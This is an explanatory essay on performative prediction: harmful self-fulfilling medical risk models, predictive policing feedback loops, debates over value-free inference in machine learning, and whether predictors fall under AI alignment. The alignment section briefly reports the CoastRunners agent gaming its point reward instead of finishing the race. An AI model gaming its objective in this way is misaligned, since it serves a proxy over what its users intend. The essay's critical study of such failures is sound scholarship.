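More than one prediction can be stable, meaning that retraining the model on its own data leaves the prediction unchanged. In the hospital with a 25% threshold, 0% and 30% are both stable, so engineers who take stability as a sign that the model is right may accept either one. If the loss is squared error, 0% is also optimal, but only in the sense that it makes the predictions as accurate as possible.

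A stable model can also differ from the optimal one because exaggerated predictions may have a lower average error. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same example could describe a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. With one choice of numbers, if the bank predicts that 75% of risky borrowers and 25% of safe ones will default, exactly those shares do. If it predicts 83% and 17%, the actual shares are 77% and 23%. The second pair of predictions is wrong, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the outcomes have become easier to predict. A bank that rewarded its engineers only for accuracy would encourage them to push more risky borrowers into default.

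Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. The hospital case does not meet the second condition, because a tiny change in a prediction near the threshold determines whether 30 people live.

Some situations have no stable model. Suppose a drug always prevents a heart attack that would otherwise be certain, and doctors prescribe it to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%. Patients with a high predicted risk would get the drug and avoid the heart attack, while those with a low predicted risk would go untreated and have one. The model's prediction would therefore switch between 0% and 100% each time it was retrained.

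In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can defeat it. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may choose predictions partly at random can always achieve calibration, however people react. In the drug example, a hospital could randomly give half its patients a prediction of 50% and the other half 49.9%. The first half would get the drug and stay well, while the second half would all have heart attacks. This matches the predicted rate of about 50%, but the hospital could have prevented every heart attack. Perdomo stresses that calibrated predictions like these can still be undesirable.

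*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the results on stability by showing that a broad class of common learning algorithms settles into a stable mixture of models, however people respond to the predictions. This helps explain why retraining often doesn't become unstable, but a stable mixture can still be bad for patients.

### Models that look accurate because they do harm

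van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a medical model can harm patients and still pass the usual tests. In their main example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws it from the patients it helps.

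The next table adds invented numbers, with the same number of patients in each group. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the model ranks survivors above other patients.

| | Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: everyone treated** | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| **After: only slow-growing tumours treated** | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

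The model ranks patients better after deployment because more of the people it expected to die have died.

The general result assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors now treat only the group with the better predicted survival, and the treatment harms neither group, the ROC area cannot fall. If doctors used to treat everyone, and the treatment would have helped the group that no longer gets it, using the model has harmed those patients, however accurately it predicted past outcomes. In the researchers' simulations, the ROC area of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

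A helpful model can appear to have failed. Suppose doctors give a preventive drug to people with a predicted heart attack risk of 40% but not to people with a predicted risk of 10%, and the drug cuts the higher risk to 10%. The two groups now have the same risk, so the model's ROC area falls to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Managers who monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model.

Calibration is a more sensitive check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to patients, because either doctors treat everyone as before or the changes in treatment have no effect. In the radiotherapy example, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours would be 20% instead of the predicted 40%, which should prompt an investigation.

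The hospital might instead assume that the model is out of date and retrain it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes where this could lead, using a hypothetical model that decides who may go on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives a transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival. The cut-off is 10%, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. After retraining on such cases, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance, even if ECMO has improved.

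### Evidence from intensive care

These results come from mathematics, simulations and hypothetical cases, which cannot show how often such harm occurs. The closest clinical evidence concerns doctors' own predictions about people in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors often withdraw life support when they expect a poor outcome, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) explains that a mistaken prediction of this kind affects medical knowledge as well as the patient, because nobody can learn from an error that stays hidden.

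In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. They studied 2,391 people treated at one American centre. Of these, 1,431 either died after doctors withdrew life support, or died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest when doctors might have limited their treatment. Three or four specialists reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

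In 63.8% of cases, at least one specialist put the patient's chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did. In 70 cases, about 5% of the total, every specialist put it at 5% or more. The typical estimate was below 1%, so the specialists thought most of these patients had almost no chance. Nobody can check these estimates. The specialists knew the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

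Some hospitals have kept patients on life support despite poor test results. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that long-term follow-up of a group of such patients found no unexpected late recoveries. The hospital in that study combined several tests and usually waited at least seven days before deciding, whereas in Elmer's study doctors withdrew life support because of expected brain damage after a median of 76 hours. Self-fulfilling predictions may therefore be rare when doctors are careful and patient, and more common when they decide early.

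Doctors change their predictions when they see a model's output. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a randomised study of 51 cancer specialists, found that seeing a hypothetical algorithm's survival estimates moved the doctors' own estimates closer to an established prognostic index. The patients were fictional, so the study could not show whether using the algorithm would help patients live longer.

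### Predictive policing

Police forces that use software to decide where to patrol can create a similar loop, because where officers patrol affects which crimes they record. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of drug crime, but police have recorded 11 offences in the first and 10 in the second. Each day the software sends officers to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, where they find two more offences. After 100 days the records show 211 offences in the first neighbourhood and still 10 in the second. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that such loops arise in a more general model. It also shows that crimes reported by the public weaken the loop but do not remove it, and that police can prevent it by adjusting the data they give the software.

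Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the idea with police records from Oakland, California. Using a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics, they estimated that drug use was fairly even across Oakland. But police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

The researchers then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, to the drug records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The predicted gap between targeted areas and other areas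 widened over time. Because the 20% figure was assumed, the simulation shows that a feedback loop can occur, but not how strong a real one would be.

Critics of Lum and Isaac's study objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests and did not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that they chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent check. Their data also included reports that led to no arrest. She argues that crime reports can be biased too, because some neighbourhoods report more of their crime than others.

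A field experiment in Los Angeles found no sign that predictive policing increased racial bias in arrests. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in three police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, an algorithm and a human analyst each mapped 20 small areas to patrol, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. Arrests in the mapped areas were roughly twice as high with the algorithm's maps, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

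Two of the authors, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol, but the random choice of maps makes the comparison fairly convincing. The trial compared an algorithm with an analyst, so it would show no difference if both sent police to the same over-policed neighbourhoods. The authors acknowledge that they cannot tell whether arrests were biased under both methods. They also warn that the result may not hold for drug offences and other crimes that police find mainly by looking for them, which are the crimes Lum and Isaac studied.

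*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) suggests that the loop is common but not inevitable. It ran three systems on crime data from Baltimore. Racial bias grew in most scenarios, but in some it did not, because the pattern of reported crime shifted and drew police to other neighbourhoods.

Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, but American agencies still use predictive methods, including some that select people instead of places. In September 2026 Techdirt reported on a 404 Media investigation into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass leads to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. This could produce a loop like Oakland's if the units learn from what police find in these stops, because police find nothing on drivers they never stop. The European Union's ban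 on predicting crime solely from profiling applies to predictions about individuals, so it generally does not cover software that only maps where crime is likely.

### Predicting the result of each action

The hospital in the first example could ask for two predictions: a 30% chance of survival with treatment and a 0% chance without it. Neither depends on what the hospital decides, so each question again has one right answer, and evidence can show that an answer is wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues call this approach prediction under intervention. It also works for public forecasts if publishing a forecast counts as an action, and the same would apply to an advanced AI predictor whose outputs influenced the world.

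Predicting how a patient would fare with and without a treatment requires better data than ordinary prediction, because each patient either gets the treatment or does not, and nobody observes the alternative. If doctors tend to treat stronger patients, treated patients will live longer even if the treatment is useless. A randomised trial solves this problem, but it must be large and record enough about each patient to support individual predictions. Without a trial, researchers need records of everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome, and they can rarely be sure that they have them. If doctors nearly always withdraw life support from people with a certain test result, the records include almost nobody with that result who stayed on it, so no statistical method can work out from them how many would have woken up.

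Hospitals can also test the model itself by giving it to some randomly chosen doctors but not others and comparing how their patients fare, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. This measures the effect of using the model compared with having none. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, point out that the original framework of performative prediction cannot represent that effect, because it only compares deployed models with each other. However, such trials can take years, and treatments may change enough in that time to make the model outdated.

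Even with perfect predictions for every action, a hospital would still need to make a value judgement to decide what to do. Suppose it has one ECMO machine and two patients who need it. The machine would raise Ana's chance of survival from 0% to 30% and Ben's from 60% to 80%. Ben is more likely to survive on the machine, but Ana gains more from it. A hospital that wants to save as many lives as possible should choose Ana. One that thinks everyone in need deserves an equal chance might draw lots.

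Someone must also decide what counts as a good outcome. Elmer and colleagues counted it as a good outcome when a patient left hospital conscious but dependent on others, partly because most such patients improve later. In many other studies, still being in that condition after three or six months counts as a bad outcome. Even if a city knew how many burglaries and arrests each patrol plan would lead to, it would still have to decide how many extra arrests it would accept to prevent one burglary.

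## Whether values can be kept out of the predictor

Defenders of neutral prediction accept that people need moral and political values to choose what to predict and how to act on the prediction, but they hold that the predictor itself only estimates. On their view, once a court has decided to predict new arrests within two years, the share of people with a given record whom police arrest again is a fact, which a model can estimate well or badly. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer who disagree about bail can still agree that the share is 28%.

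This defence applies the value-free ideal to machine learning. The ideal concerns only the inference from evidence to conclusion, so values may still influence which problems scientists study and what society does with the results. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes how philosophers responded to the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s by separating the discovery of an idea from its justification, which was to rest only on reason and evidence.

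### The cost of accepting a false hypothesis

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) thought the usual objections to this ideal were weak. Choosing a research topic involves values, but the choice comes before the research, and scientists can try to keep their personal biases in check. He argued instead that scientists can't avoid value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a manufacturer should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

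Statisticians make this decision whenever they choose a significance level. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a false alarm in one of every 20 tests where there is nothing to find. A footnote in Rudner's paper quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had considered that sure enough.

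Rudner was analysing what scientific method requires. He left it to sociologists and psychologists to find out whether scientists consciously weigh moral consequences.

### Reporting only a probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires judging how bad an error would be, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because they cannot know what people will use them for. In his example, tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor wants to vaccinate a child with it, and a vet wants to vaccinate a monkey.

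Suppose a batch of vaccine has a 0.1% chance of being contaminated. For a child, injecting contaminated vaccine might be 10,000 times as bad as withholding clean vaccine. The expected harm of injecting is then 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, against 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 for withholding, so the doctor should wait. If the ratio for a monkey is only 100, the expected harm of injecting is 0.1, and the vet should go ahead. A scientist who declared the batch "safe" or "unsafe" would mislead one of them, but if she reports the 0.1% probability, each can weigh the harms for their own patient.

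Rudner had already objected to this division of labour, which seems to suit risk scores because a model can supply the probability and a court can set the threshold. In his view, a scientist who determines that a probability is 0.1% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.1%. That hypothesis could also be false, and people could suffer as a result.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including hypotheses about probabilities. Later defenders add that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. A skater can be fairly confident that the ice will hold without first accepting a claim about how confident she is. But Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. Another difficulty was that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without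 attaching probabilities.

His reply works better for a computer than for a scientist, because a model that outputs 0.32 has only done arithmetic, without anyone accepting a hypothesis. But a county that prints "68% Likely Arrest Free" on a sheet for judges is vouching for the number. Applied to the New Mexico cases, the Calaveras sheet's figure for the highest score would have been 13 percentage points too low. Defendants with that score would have looked riskier than they were, and courts could have set stricter conditions than they intended. Whoever publishes such a figure has to decide that it is accurate enough for judges to use, which raises Rudner's question again.

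In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion in a similar way. She agrees that critics were right to reject his original argument, but revives it for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by considering the form in which they must communicate their results. The designers of the Public Safety Assessment, for example, had to decide which levels of risk were close enough to share a single score.

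The philosopher Isaac Levi took a third position in 1960. He agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but argued that only epistemic values should determine when they do. For Levi, accepting a hypothesis means believing it in the course of seeking the truth, which is different from acting on it. A scientist could believe that the vaccine is clean and still refuse to inject it. How much evidence she needs to believe it depends on the standards of inference she shares with other scientists. Levi's position suits a geologist dating a rock better than a company selling risk scores, because the company's customers buy the scores to act on them.

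In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas revived Rudner's argument and extended it to earlier stages of research. Using studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, she argued that scientists risk harmful errors when they choose a method, characterise their data and interpret the results. For example, a researcher looking at tissue from exposed animals may have to decide whether a borderline sample shows a tumour. Counting it as a tumour makes the chemical look more dangerous. Jeffrey's scientist would have to make many such decisions before she had a probability to report. People make the same kind of decision when they label data to train a prediction model, such as when they judge whether a comment breaks a forum's rules.

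### Error costs inside a model

In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) applies the argument to models that sort cases into two classes. He argues that engineers have to weigh errors while they build a model, whereas earlier writers had mostly discussed the risk of accepting a finished hypothesis or model. His example is a bank that sorts loan applicants into low and high risk. Lending to someone who defaults is the worse mistake if the bank cares most about security, but turning away a good customer is worse if it is keen to take risks. The engineers set how heavily the training procedure penalises each mistake, and different penalties produce different models from the same data.

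Suppose 28 of 100 applicants with identical records default. With ordinary squared error, the model learns to predict 28%. If the bank makes errors about defaulters count three times as much, the average penalty for a prediction q becomes 3 × 0.28(1 − q)² + 0.72q², which is smallest when q is 54%. If the bank rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, it would now turn these applicants away, although their default rate is still 28%.

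A defender of neutrality has a good answer to this example. The bank could train the model with equal weights, keep the undistorted estimate of 28%, and reject any applicant whose estimated risk of default is above 25%, which is the right threshold when a missed default is three times as bad as a false alarm. The decision is the same, but the bank's values are in the threshold, where people can see and change them.

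Jeffrey's division of labour works perfectly only if the model can learn the true rate for every kind of applicant. When the model cannot, the loss function affects which applicants get wrong estimates, and Schervish's theorem implies that even training a model to report probabilities involves some weighting of errors. The division is still good engineering advice, but the estimates still depend on how errors are weighted.

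Karaca also identifies a step he considers purely epistemic. Once someone has chosen the test data and the performance measure, comparing the model's predictions with the recorded labels requires no social values. This seems right, because a person who wants the model to succeed and one who wants it to fail should count the same number of errors. Deciding whether that number is low enough is a separate judgement that depends on what the model is for.

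Justin Biddle made a broader case in 2020 about tools that predict reoffending. As Sterkenburg summarises it, Biddle finds value judgements in how developers frame the problem, choose data, trade accuracy against ease of explanation, define fairness, and decide what the tool outputs and how much to disclose. Sterkenburg notes that Biddle uses "algorithm" first for the procedure that learns from data and later for the trained model it produces. Much of Biddle's case concerns the trained model and its use, so one could accept that part and still believe that the learning procedure is neutral.

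### Two arguments that no algorithm is neutral

Johnson aims to close this gap by showing that values are part of the inference itself. Every learner needs assumptions and standards, which she calls canons of inference. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn proposed a list of such standards for science: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Defenders of the value-free ideal treat the values on this list as epistemic and exclude moral and political values. Johnson's first argument, which draws on the philosopher Helen Longino and has two versions, is that nobody can cleanly separate the two kinds of value.

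One version concerns justification. Kuhn's list of standards for judging theories includes consistency with what scientists already accept, while some feminist philosophers favour theories that depart from it. If accepted theories have ignored women, preferring consistency helps preserve the omission, and preferring novelty may help correct it. Johnson concludes that choosing between the two standards depends on social and political values. But a preference can have political effects without resting on political reasons. A physicist may want a new theory to fit the old ones because the old ones have passed many tests, which is a reason to think they are close to the truth.

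In the other version, a value that seems epistemic comes to reflect the politics of its setting. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials did not account for average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Two decades later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have, and that many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson argues that the researchers preferred a simple theory with one kind of patient, and that this preference built male privilege into the result because medicine treated men as the standard case.

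Her explanation of why the mistake lasted so long is plausible, but whether simplicity itself was political is less clear. The researchers assumed that one dose suited everyone. Measuring the drug in women's blood would have shown that this was false, so the assumption could be rejected on accuracy alone. The case shows that social values can hide a factual error, but it does not show that values and facts are impossible to separate.

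Johnson's second argument is from inductive risk. An image recogniser that detects people with only 75% accuracy could be acceptable for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy to avoid pedestrians. She also interprets the COMPAS dispute as being about inductive risk, because people who want equal false positive rates think that wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous is an especially serious mistake.

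Johnson then considers defenders who claim neutrality only for updating probabilities on fixed evidence. She repeats Rudner's reply and adds that judges treat a score as expert advice, so it can influence their rulings whatever its designers intended. Defenders might answer that although scientists are poor at holding exact degrees of belief, computers could come much closer. Johnson calls this argument interesting and does not try to refute it. Her main answer is that it would apply to very little of machine learning, because most programs go beyond probabilities to classify people or automate decisions. If her first argument is sound, even programs that only output probabilities may not be neutral, since someone has to choose the methods that produce them.

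The point about classification applies to many programs, but it does not apply to a tool that reports a calibrated probability and leaves the decision to a judge. For such tools, her argument depends on whether choosing a learning method must involve moral or political values.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Ravit Dotan argued in 2021 that values cannot be kept out of the predictor. She wanted an argument that did not depend on historical examples, so she based it on the no-free-lunch theorems, which limit what any learning method can achieve without assumptions.

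A hypothetical clinic has records of young non-smokers, who all stayed well, and older smokers, who all fell ill. It wants to predict what will happen to young smokers and older non-smokers, whom it has never seen. One model predicts that smokers will fall ill, and another predicts that older people will. Both fit the records perfectly.

| What is true of young smokers | What is true of older non-smokers | "Smokers fall ill" | "Older people fall ill" |
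|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Well | 2 of 2 right | 0 of 2 right |
| Well | Ill | 0 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right |
| Ill | Ill | 1 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| Well | Well | 1 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |

Each model is right half the time on average across the four possibilities, and so is any other rule the clinic might use. David Wolpert's 1996 version of the theorem shows more generally that all learning methods have the same average accuracy on unseen cases if every possible world counts equally.

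Other versions do not assume that all possibilities count equally. One, in a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, applies to any method that learns from fewer than half of the possible inputs. For every such method, there is a situation in which some rule would never be wrong, yet the method has at least a one in seven chance of producing a model that is wrong at least an eighth of the time. So no method is reliable in every possible world. The theorems do not show that all methods are equally good in the actual world, where patterns usually continue and some methods plainly predict better than others.

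Sterkenburg sets out Dotan's argument in three steps. Without assumptions about the problem, predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. Other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, would then need a justification that does not appeal to accuracy, and one is hard to find. That makes moral, social and political values natural candidates for deciding between hypotheses.

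Sterkenburg accepts a weaker form of the first step. Dotan says that all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy, which follows only if all possibilities count equally. Counting them equally amounts to assuming that the world is random and that nobody can learn anything about it. But her argument needs only the claim that learning requires assumptions, which the other versions of the theorem support.

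The third step is weaker. In the example, if the illness is a lung disease, a doctor who knows that tobacco damages the lungs has a reason to trust the first model. Her reason is a belief about patients, which could be wrong, but it is not a moral or political value. The theorems prove that learners need assumptions, but they don't establish what kind of reason can support one.

### Epistemic reasons for choosing a method

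Sterkenburg develops this point by separating the problem a learner has to solve from how it solves it. Choosing the outcome, the form of the output and the penalty for errors defines the problem. The gap between data and conclusion appears only afterwards, when the learner has to generalise. He then divides a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning from data and a set of assumptions about the subject, a distinction he developed with Peter Grünwald.

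People can choose the assumptions because they believe them. Suppose a chemist is confident that each crystalline substance has one crystal form. She can then predict the form of other samples of a salt from a single sample. Engineers can do the same. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits, one of the first of the kind now common in image recognition. They designed it on the assumption that a detector useful in one part of an image, such as an edge detector, would be useful in other parts too. They included this assumption because it is true of handwriting, and it helped the network to generalise.

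One could ask what justifies those beliefs, and then what justifies the answer. David Hume argued in the 18th century that this series of questions has no satisfactory end, because any argument that the future will resemble the past already assumes that it will. Johnson suggests that a decision to stop asking must be pragmatic and therefore rests on non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg answers that this assumes engineers have to make such a decision. Moral values cannot provide an ultimate justification either, or they would have solved Hume's problem. This seems to me the best reply to the general argument, because a lack of conclusive evidence for a belief does not make it a value judgement.

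General learning rules can have epistemic support of a different kind. A common rule is to take a set of candidate models and choose the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the cases are independent draws from one population, learning theory guarantees that, with enough data, this rule will probably find a model nearly as accurate as the best candidate, whatever the population is like. For a finite set of H candidates, a standard result says that the following number of cases is enough to come within ε of the best error rate with probability at least 1 − δ:

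n = (2/ε²) × ln(2H/δ)

With 1,000 candidates, about 8,500 cases are enough to be 95% sure of coming within 5 percentage points of the best candidate's accuracy, and with a million candidates, about 14,000 are enough. Engineers therefore have a reason to limit the number of candidates even if they care only about accuracy. According to Johnson, social context determines whether to prefer simplicity, but this argument for simplicity is a proof that applies in any context that meets its conditions.

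The proof does not establish how close to the best is close enough, or whether 95% is sure enough. A team collecting data for a cancer test should probably demand more accuracy and certainty than a team building a light switch, so Rudner's question applies as soon as someone uses the mathematics for a practical purpose.

Sterkenburg finds other non-epistemic considerations in how the digit reader was built. The natural penalty counts each misread digit as one error, but the training method needs a penalty that changes smoothly, so LeCun's team used squared error. They also had to choose starting values for the network, and accuracy did not determine a unique choice. Theorists often assume that cases are drawn independently from a single population, partly because this makes the mathematics easier. The training images came from mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and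 someone had to judge that this handwriting was representative enough. The team reported that the network failed on some writing styles missing from its training data.

Several of these considerations are practical rather than moral, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether the difference matters. Computational convenience is not a political value, but when a convenient choice makes a model worse at reading some people's handwriting or estimating some defendants' risk, convenience alone does not justify the choice to those people.

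He explicitly denies that he is defending a value-free stage of machine learning. He isolates the learning algorithm to make its epistemic reasons easier to see, but admits that the isolation may not last, because the boundary between defining a problem and solving it blurs in real projects. His account also fits modern systems less well, because large neural networks often generalise well despite having far more parameters than classical theory recommends, and theorists do not fully understand why.

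### Who controls the assumptions

Opaque models also make it harder to identify the assumptions in use. The chemist can state her belief about crystals and defend it, but a network may learn to detect cancer from marks on a scan that have nothing to do with medicine, without its engineers realising it. In that case, no one chose the network's assumption on the grounds that it was true.

Ratti's 2026 chapter on epistemic control gives two conditions for scientists to keep control of such a system. "Tracking" means that the system's behaviour responds to the standards of the field, as when a cancer detector responds to signs of cancer. "Tracing" means that at least one scientist can understand how the system reached its results in terms the field accepts. Both come in degrees, and what they require depends on the goal. Biologists cannot translate a large network's internal features into an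 explanation of how a tumour grows, but they can check its classification of tumours against clinical and laboratory measurements. They therefore keep more control when the goal is to classify than to explain.

He also argues that epistemic standards call for judgement. A hospital might want training data that are representative and complete, but records from a poor district may have many gaps. Including them makes the data more representative and less complete. Both standards serve accuracy, so the conflict between them does not show that accuracy is political. But the choice between them affects how well the model will work for patients in that district, and the hospital owes those patients a reason for it.

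An accurate predictor can also change what its users value, even if nobody built those values into it. Researchers in cancer genomics have traditionally wanted to explain how the disease works, but machine learning is much better at predicting and classifying than at explaining. Ratti argues that adopting it pushes the field towards prediction and classification. Courts may face similar pressure. A judge who has a good forecast of rearrest, but no forecast of what detention does to someone's job and family, may come to treat rearrest as the main issue.

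### Which claims survive

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that values shape prediction systems as a whole. Jeffrey's defenders accept that values influence the choice of question and the decision that follows the prediction. The care-management score shows how much the choice of question can matter.

There is also good evidence that values, or choices that need a moral defence, enter the inference in practice. Engineers have to pick a loss function and decide when the data are representative enough and the model is good enough to release. When a model is imperfect, these decisions help determine who gets an inaccurate estimate. If every reasonable choice led to nearly the same predictions, that would be a substantial defence of a particular model's neutrality. Developers could test this by training several versions and comparing the results.

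The claim that no inference can be value-free is still contested. The arguments from underdetermination and the no-free-lunch theorems do not establish it, because an assumption can rest on beliefs about the world rather than values. The argument from inductive risk gives it more support. Sterkenburg notes that philosophers generally consider this the strongest argument, though he doesn't assess it himself. But it applies most clearly when someone accepts, publishes or uses a result, and it might not apply to an ideal reasoner who updated probabilities privately and perfectly. Hospitals and courts don't use predictors like that, so whether value-free inference is possible in principle matters less to patients and defendants than to philosophers.

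### Why value-laden need not mean biased

In a 2018 Pew survey that Johnson cites, 40% of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions free from human bias, while 58% thought programs would always reflect that bias. Human influence can be beneficial, though the survey question implies that it is a defect. For example, if a drug company demands unusually strong evidence of safety because it cares about patients, that moral value affects its conclusions and makes its tests more trustworthy.

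Values can legitimately affect an inference by determining how much evidence is enough. Douglas argues that they have a role wherever mistakes would have consequences beyond science. But concern about a mistake is not evidence. A court that fears violent crime may reasonably lower the threshold at which it acts, but its fear is no reason to believe that a defendant's risk is 40% when 20% of similar defendants reoffend. A score of 40% based on that fear would be both value-laden and unreliable.

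The word "bias" adds to the confusion because engineers call the assumptions that let a model generalise its "inductive bias". Karaca points out that this need not involve racial or gender bias. The digit reader's assumption about images, for example, is an inductive bias that treats nobody unfairly. But a model can be discriminatory even if its engineers thought only about accuracy, for example when the training data underrepresent a group. Training cannot correct this because the model is trained to match those data.

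Even though the value-free ideal fails, some values are more acceptable than others. Rudner concluded that to be objective, scientists must be precise about which value judgements they are making and which they might have made instead. He wrote that ignoring these judgements leaves an essential part of scientific method out of control. The kidney study met his standard by stating its cost ratio and showing how the results changed with it. For choices that a single number cannot express, Johnson proposes ethical review boards for machine learning, modelled on those that approve research on human subjects. Such a board could ask a developer to defend the choice of label and the weighting of errors before a hospital or court relied on the model.

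## Whether predictors belong within AI alignment

Alignment researchers try to make an AI system's objectives and behaviour fit what people intend or value. Much of their work concerns systems that act, such as agents that write software or send messages for someone. Training also gives a prediction model an objective, which is to match the labels its developers chose, so some writers want alignment to cover risk scores and diagnostic tools. Others think this would give one name to problems with different causes and remedies. People on either side can accept that a biased score does serious harm.

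### The case for a wide definition

In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) describe racially biased parole recommendations, predictive policing and health tools as cases of "social value misalignment", meaning that the tools do not fit values such as fairness, or what society wants them to do. One of their examples is the care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

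Predictors and agents can both fail because people write down an objective that only roughly matches their aim, and the system then achieves the objective but not the aim. Gabriel and Ghazavi give the example of an agent trained to score points in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It learned to go round in circles, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race. Its engineers used points as a proxy for winning, much as the care-management score used cost as a proxy for need. Better optimisation would not have solved either problem. An agent that collected points faster would still not have finished the race, and a perfect forecast of spending would still have ranked Black patients below equally ill White ones.

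Whether a system counts as aligned also depends on what it is supposed to align with. Gabriel and Ghazavi distinguish a user's instructions, intentions and preferences from values more broadly. The care-management score predicted cost well, as its developer instructed, but did not fit the stated intention of finding patients with complex health needs. If a hospital had wanted only to predict spending, the score would have fitted its intention too, but a very ill patient who missed out on a place could still have objected. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed or unethical, and that most technical work considers a single operator. They want systems that affect many people to follow principles that those people widely endorse.

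*Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) extends alignment to the institutions that use prediction models. One of its cases is a child welfare agency that introduced a more accurate model to flag high-risk families. Caseworkers overrode the model's estimates more often than was justified, so its greater accuracy did not guarantee better decisions. In predictive policing, software that treats its data fairly can still produce unfair patterns if earlier patrols shaped those data.

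Osoba and colleagues also map where American courts and prisons use risk scores. In 1994 Virginia introduced a sentencing score designed to divert 25% of the lowest-risk offenders to punishments other than prison. In 1999 it developed a second score to find the highest-risk offenders, and judges could then increase the sentences of high-risk sex offenders as much as threefold. Both scores predict reoffending, but one was used to shorten time in prison and the other to lengthen it, a difference that an audit of their accuracy would miss. Osoba and colleagues therefore also recommend remedies outside the model, such as oversight and compensation for people harmed by an imperfect tool.

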